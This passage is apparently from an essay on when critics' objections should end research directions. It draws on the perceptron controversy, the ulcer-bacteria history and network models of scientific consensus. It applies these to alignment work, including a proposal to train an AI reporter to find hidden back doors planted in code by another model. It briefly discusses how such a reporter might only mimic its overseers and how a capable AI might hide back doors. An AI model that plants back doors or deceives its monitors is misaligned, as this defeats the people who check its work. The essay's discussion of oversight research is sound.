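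The pilots would take 20 weeks in total, while the expert could probably score 100 ideas in a couple of days. If the field has plenty of equally good ideas and very few people to test them, the expert's first impression could still be a sensible way to choose which ten to test, but it would be a bad reason to rule out the other 90 permanently.

The calculation also assumes that a pilot is possible. For a method meant for AI systems that people can't check, the results of a small test on today's models might have a correlation of only 0.1 with what eventually matters, or even a negative one if the test favours methods that only look good to people. In those cases, critics can still improve their accuracy by finding the specific step where the method fails.

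### Which early objections deserve the most trust

Almost all of these studies measure how well people rank ideas, and none measures how often a critic who describes a specific failure is right. The experts who got 48.9% were guessing which of two methods would score higher, not claiming that either couldn't work. We can learn very little from their results about a critic who shows that a proof has a false step.

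An objection deserves the most trust when the proposer can check it immediately, because nobody has to rely on the critic's record. Examples are that the dataset doesn't exist or that the proof fails for a hollow cube. Even a correct objection of this kind shows only that the current version of the proposal fails, and another dataset or an extra condition may be enough to fix the problem.

A counterexample comes close behind if it explains how the method would fail and which assumptions that failure depends on. ARC's counterexample about hidden codes does this, as did the objection to debate that some arguments have flaws nobody can find. People can check the reasoning right away but may have to argue for years about whether the assumptions will hold. Such an objection is a good reason to stop claiming that the method works in every case, but it is a good reason to stop the work only if the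 assumptions are likely to be true of the systems that matter and no version of the method can avoid the failure.

The objection "We've seen this idea before and it didn't work" can be very useful when the critic explains why. ARC's contest suggests that newcomers often have the same ideas, so the critic may well be right that this one isn't new. But proposals that look alike can differ in the detail that matters, as the winner who disputed ARC's classification argued. The proposer should ask for the earlier counterexample and try it on the new version.

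A prediction that an idea will turn out worse than the alternatives deserves much less weight, even from an expert on the topic. If researchers can test the idea in two weeks, they should. If no test is possible, they should ask a few critics to write down their reasons before hearing one another's opinions. Five critics who independently find the same flaw are much more convincing than five who share a vague doubt, which they may have picked up from the same respected colleague.

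The least reliable objection is that an idea isn't exciting. In Si and colleagues' study, the AI-generated ideas that reviewers found more exciting beforehand tended to seem less exciting once carried out.

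## When a workable direction is stopped

Suppose a critic talks two teams out of their projects, one of which would have worked. A year later the two projects look the same, because for each there is only a proposal and an objection, with no results.

People discover that a direction was wrongly stopped only if somebody continues it anyway or returns to it later. Famous cases from the history of science can therefore show how wrong stops happen, but not how often. Suppose researchers wrongly abandon ten directions, and each year there is a 3% chance that somebody will return to any given one and make it work. After 20 years, historians would know about four or five of the ten. Every case they knew about would end with the idea succeeding, and the remaining directions would still look like bad ideas.

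### What a perceptron can't compute

The best-known case in AI is the perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine pioneered by Frank Rosenblatt. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) describes it as making decisions by adding up evidence from many small tests. Each test gives a 0 or a 1. The machine multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

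In the simplest version, each test looks at a single input. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the output is 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than the threshold θ. Now suppose somebody wants this perceptron to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A hall light with a switch at each end works like this. The weights would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- For inputs 0 and 0, the output must be 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
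- For inputs 1 and 0, the output must be 1, so w₁ > θ.
- For inputs 0 and 1, the output must be 1, so w₂ > θ.
- For inputs 1 and 1, the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the first and last inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2θ, but adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights works, however long the machine is trained.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and another outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the difference is above 0.5.

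| x₁ | x₂ | First unit | Second unit | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert allowed more powerful perceptrons than the one in this proof. If a single test may use both inputs, it can compute exclusive-or by itself. The harder problem was how many inputs a single test must use as the total number grows. According to a set of course notes called *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a perceptron can tell whether an odd number of n inputs are 1 only if at least one test uses all n of them. For a picture made of 1,000 squares, at least one of the tests, which were supposed to be small, would have to cover the whole picture.

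They also proved that if each test covers only a small area, a perceptron can't determine whether a figure is in one piece. You can draw their argument with three long horizontal lines. At each end, a short stroke joins either the top two lines or the bottom two. If both strokes join the same pair, the remaining line is separate. If they join different pairs, the figure is in one piece.

When both strokes join the top pair, the figure is disconnected, so the total must not exceed the threshold. Moving either stroke down alone connects the figure, so each move must add enough to push the total over the threshold. No single test covers both ends, so moving both strokes adds both amounts and raises the total further. The perceptron then classifies the figure as connected when it isn't. This is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or, with the strokes in place of the inputs.

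These theorems are correct, but they are about machines with one layer of adjustable weights. The book also gave the opinion that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile", but it called this an intuitive judgement and said somebody should find out whether it was right.

They had some reason for doubt. Choosing weights by hand is easy for a network with three units, but a useful network has to learn its own. Rosenblatt's single-layer machines had a reliable training rule, and in 1969 nobody had shown a comparably good one for several layers. Researchers popularised such a method, back-propagation, in the 1980s, and today's language models are networks with many layers. So the flaw ruled out perceptrons with one layer and limited tests, but further work on neural networks could fix it.

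### How much damage the book did

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) questions the usual story that *Perceptrons* stopped neural network research for about twenty years. In what Olazaran calls the official interpretation, the book showed that progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon them. He argues that this interpretation came from the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols by rules. Symbolic AI was gaining money and authority, and the official story made its success look justified. Olazaran found considerable room for different readings of the results among the researchers themselves.

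Money probably mattered a great deal. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* notes that Olazaran quotes an official at the US Office of Naval Research, which helped fund Rosenblatt, on how much more ARPA was spending on symbolic AI. Limited hardware may have mattered too. A commenter under *The Perceptron Controversy* argued that large neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon twenty years earlier. If so, even researchers who ignored the book would have had to wait for better hardware, so the book delayed their work by less than twenty years.

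In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, Seymour Papert complained that the usual story gave him a part in a romantic fairy tale.

How much *Perceptrons* contributed to the decline of neural network research in the 1970s is a matter of judgement, because we can't know what would have happened without it. It probably gave funders who already preferred symbolic AI a respectable reason to stop paying for work on neural networks. They could treat its theorem about single-layer networks and its hunch about multilayer ones as a single result, which made the hunch seem as certain as the theorem.

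A closed dispute is also hard to reopen. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) explains that once one side has won, other people build on its view, and the losers find it increasingly hard to make their arguments sound plausible. Some of the losers accept defeat, and others keep working in isolation. According to Olazaran, the neural network dispute closed in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s.

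### The bacterial theory of ulcers

Doctors in the nineteenth century already had two main explanations for peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine), excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria in the stomach lining.

In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that causes most ulcers, and they won the 2005 Nobel Prize for the discovery. Some historians say Palmer's study set back research on stomach bacteria by 20 years, and others say 30.

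Palmer's likely error was his choice of stain, the dye that makes tissue visible under a microscope. Šešelja and Straßer explain in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that he used hematoxylin and eosin, which are excellent for showing tissue structure. Warren and Marshall used a silver stain, which shows the bacteria well. Doctors still use Palmer's stain to look for the bacteria, but it can miss them when there are few, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and Therapeutic Efficacy of Helicobacter pylori Infection in Pediatric Patients*.

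The size of the study made this worse. Examining 1,180 people instead of 50 makes a result much more convincing if the only worry is bad luck, but it can't correct for a stain that hardly ever shows the bacterium.

Somebody could have caught the problem at the time. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned, in a paper Palmer cited, that his kind of stain was unsuitable for detecting them. Šešelja and Straßer conclude that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, because its supporters had good replies to the objections and plenty of research left to do.

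Palmer may not have stopped much research, because most researchers had apparently already given up on bacteria as a cause of ulcers by 1954. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the eleven years before his study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or one formed from it.

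Their wider search of a medical database gave a similar result. From 1943 to 1953, 10 of 2,579 papers on peptic ulcers also mentioned bacteria, and from 1954 to 1964, 13 of 3,251 did. That is about 0.4% in both periods, so interest doesn't seem to have fallen after Palmer's paper, though it was already so low that it had little room to fall.

Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for giving up on the bacterial explanation. Early researchers blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't replicate their experiments. Surgeons found that they could often treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid. During the Second World War ulcers became common among soldiers, which seemed to support the theory that stress caused them. Many doctors also came to think that ulcers had several causes at once, so they didn't see acid and bacteria as competing explanations.

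The ulcer case is therefore a poor example of one famous critic ending a research direction, but it may better show how directions usually end. A theory loses a few supporters after each failed experiment, and the rest leave for a rival treatment that works. By the time a famous researcher rejects the theory in print, hardly anyone has a reason to check whether the rejection is right.

A few people kept trying. From 1958, John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics and reported great success, but he couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Someone who continues an abandoned line of research can show that abandoning it was a mistake only if other people are willing to look at the results.

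### How a group can abandon the better method

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer story to illustrate a mathematical model of how sensible scientists can settle on the wrong method. Each scientist in the model uses whichever of two methods currently seems better, updates their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to, and then chooses again. A method produces new evidence only while somebody is using it. If early bad luck persuades everyone to drop the better method, they will never get the results that would change their minds.

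Suppose everyone knows that method A succeeds half the time, but no one knows that method B succeeds 60% of the time. Four researchers start with different opinions of B, as if each had seen a few earlier attempts. Those who expect B to succeed more than half the time each try it ten times.

| Researcher | Starting opinion of B | Successes in 10 tries of B | New estimate if everybody shares results | New estimate if each hears only two neighbours |
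|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 of 5, or 60% | 2 | 16 of 35, or 46% | 10 of 25, or 40% |
| Ben | 2 of 3, or 67% | 5 | 15 of 33, or 45% | 15 of 33, or 45% |
| Cleo | 3 of 4, or 75% | 6 | 16 of 34, or 47% | 14 of 24, or 58% |
| Dev | 1 of 3, or 33% | Uses A | 14 of 33, or 42% | 9 of 23, or 39% |

The three of them had 13 successes in 30 tries, when they should have expected 18. Luck this bad or worse happens about 5% of the time. If everybody shares results, all four now think B is worse than A, so they all use A from then on and never try B again.

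In the last column, the researchers sit in a ring in the order the table lists them, and each hears only from their two neighbors. Cleo never learns about Ana's bad results, so she keeps using B. Suppose she gets 7 successes in the next round, and everybody who uses B after that gets 6. Ben hears about Cleo's 7 successes, and his estimate rises to 22 of 43, or 51%, so he goes back to B. Dev joins them after the third round and Ana after the fourth. The group ends up with the better method because Cleo didn't hear about Ana's results.

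Zollman found the same pattern in his simulations. Groups that shared everything agreed sooner, but they agreed on the worse method more often.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations under a much wider range of conditions. In Zollman's versions, the two methods had nearly equal success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 tries per round, the benefit of sharing less was under 2% when the better method succeeded 51% of the time. From 52.5% upwards, there was no detectable benefit. The benefit was also smaller in large groups. With 100 researchers, those who shared everything found the better method 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Those who talked only to their neighbours always found it, but took 1,977 rounds.

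Hearing less from each other helps researchers only when the problem is hard, meaning that they are few, they get little data at a time, and the methods are difficult to tell apart. Otherwise it slows everyone down. But Rosenstock and colleagues never saw full sharing do better at finding the right method, so Zollman's effect may still exist in other cases but be too small to detect.

Alignment seems to fit the hard conditions fairly well, since few people work on each direction and decisive results are rare. But real researchers also argue about why a method failed, which the researchers in the model can't do. Ben might have asked Ana what went wrong in her eight failures and learned that she had been using B incorrectly. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which models.

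They also point out that researchers have better remedies than hiding results, such as being more stubborn or agreeing to collect more data before dropping a method. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo had promised to try B for three rounds whatever happened, and the second and third rounds had each produced the expected 18 successes. The group would then have seen 49 successes in 90 tries, and all four would have preferred B while still sharing all their results.

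The ulcer case, if anything, supports sharing more information. Šešelja and Straßer suggest that too little information reached ulcer researchers, since the warning about Palmer's stain was already in print. Radomski and colleagues doubt that the case supports Zollman's worry, and they think other historical examples may be hard to find. When a misleading result spreads widely, more people can also spot the mistake, which usually leads to a controversy in which some of them continue the research.

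### Looking for a wrong stop in alignment

Nobody seems to have documented a case of alignment researchers stopping a workable direction because of an objection. To document one, somebody would have to show that the objection was why they stopped and that the direction later worked.

Several cases meet part of this test. Researchers at MIRI stopped most of their 2017 programme, but they made the decision themselves and nobody knows whether the work could have succeeded. Debate between AI systems faced a serious objection in 2020, but other researchers kept working on it. A mathematician who rejected ARC's central idea later withdrew his main objection, but ARC had never stopped working on it.

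This is only weak evidence that critics have been right. Alignment is a young field, and the mistakes about neural networks and ulcers took decades to recognize. A revived method for systems that people can't check might also wait years for a fair test.

### What could make a wrong stop permanent

A respected critic's mistake lasts longer because other people repeat the verdict instead of checking it. Having more funders therefore does little to protect a workable direction if they all rely on the same opinion. Suppose five funders each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all follow one expert with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 5.

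Having few funders makes this worse, because a researcher who is turned down has few other places to apply. Rosenblatt's backers had much less money than the agency that supported symbolic AI. A medical researcher in 1960 who thought bacteria lived in the stomach could have hoped for a grant from another country, but someone with an unusual alignment idea may find that every funder knows the same few advisers.

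Delay may be the most serious problem. Neural networks came back after about 20 years and the bacterial theory after 20 or 30. If a safety method is meant for AI systems that developers will build within five years, reviving it after 20 will be too late to help.

However, a short deadline is also a good argument for stopping early. A team that wastes a year on a doomed direction loses a thirtieth of its time if it has 30 years, but a fifth if it has five. Soares gave a similar reason for ending MIRI's programme. Keeping rival directions alive can also be harmful when researchers need to agree soon. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that the practices that keep a field varied can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

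A shortage of time can't settle whether critics should be harsher or gentler, because it matters more how long the direction would take. If there are five years left and a direction needs ten, stopping it loses little even if the idea is correct. Wrongly stopping a direction that could have been ready in two or three years does much more harm.

### Writing an objection that somebody can reverse

Critics can't know which of their objections are wrong, but they can write all of them so that mistakes are easier to find and reverse. Each objection needs to include the claim it refutes, the assumption it depends on, a repair that might answer it, and a result that should make people reconsider the objection.

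Palmer's study shows why the assumption matters. If everyone who repeated his conclusion had said, "There are no bacteria in the human stomach, assuming that this stain would show them," a sceptical reader could have looked up the stain and found the warning from 1940. Similarly, repeating the theorems about perceptrons with the words "if there is only one layer" would have told listeners where to look for a way around the limits.

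Now take an alignment proposal. A team wants to train one AI model, a reporter, to say whether code written by another model contains a hidden back door, which would let an attacker in. The team plans to train the reporter on programs that security experts have already checked. A critic replies:

> "This is doomed. It'll just tell you what your experts think."

The critic is right to raise the problem from the diamond vault, but leaves out the assumption, the repair and the result that would reopen the question. Here is the same objection in a form that people can reverse:

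> "I don't think this training will give you a reporter you can trust on back doors your experts would miss. On code the experts judged correctly, an honest reporter and one that predicts their opinion give the same answers, so they score the same in training. I'm assuming the experts' verdicts are your only labels and you score only the reporter's answers. You could try planting back doors yourselves, because then you'd know the truth even where the experts don't. I'd reconsider if the reporter found at least 80 of 100 planted back doors that the experts had missed and that were of a kind not used in training, with at most 5 false alarms on 100 clean programs. I don't object to using it to save the experts time on ordinary code."

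Because the critic named a result in advance, they have to take the idea seriously again if the reporter finds 85 of the back doors with two false alarms. They could still worry that a clever AI would hide back doors in ways no human would think of, but that would be a new objection with its own assumption.

The team should then get a second verdict from somebody who hasn't seen the first objection.

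In the earlier example, a working method was worth 2,400 person-months and stops were never reversed. A single critic who stopped 80% of unworkable directions and 20% of workable ones lost 15.01 person-months per direction. If the team instead stops a direction only when two such critics both object, and their mistakes are independent, it stops 64% of the unworkable directions but only 4% of the workable ones. If the two reviews take half a person-month in total, this policy gains about 2 person-months per direction.

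But the second critic has to be independent. If the second critic copies the first critic half of the time, the pair stops 12% of workable directions, and the policy loses about 6.6 person-months per direction. That is much better than relying on one critic, but worse than having no critics.

Finally, the team should get a short, fixed period to try the repair. Suppose every direction that both critics reject gets one person-month, and this rescues half of the workable ones. With the same numbers, the attempts use about 0.6 person-months per direction on average and recover about 2.4. This estimate ignores doomed directions where the repair briefly seems to work. To guard against those, the team should choose the test for the repair before starting.

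A month should be enough to plant the back doors, train the reporter on some kinds and test it on others. If it finds only 12 of the 100, the team should stop and publish the score and the test programs with the objection, so that somebody with a better model can run the same test in an afternoon.
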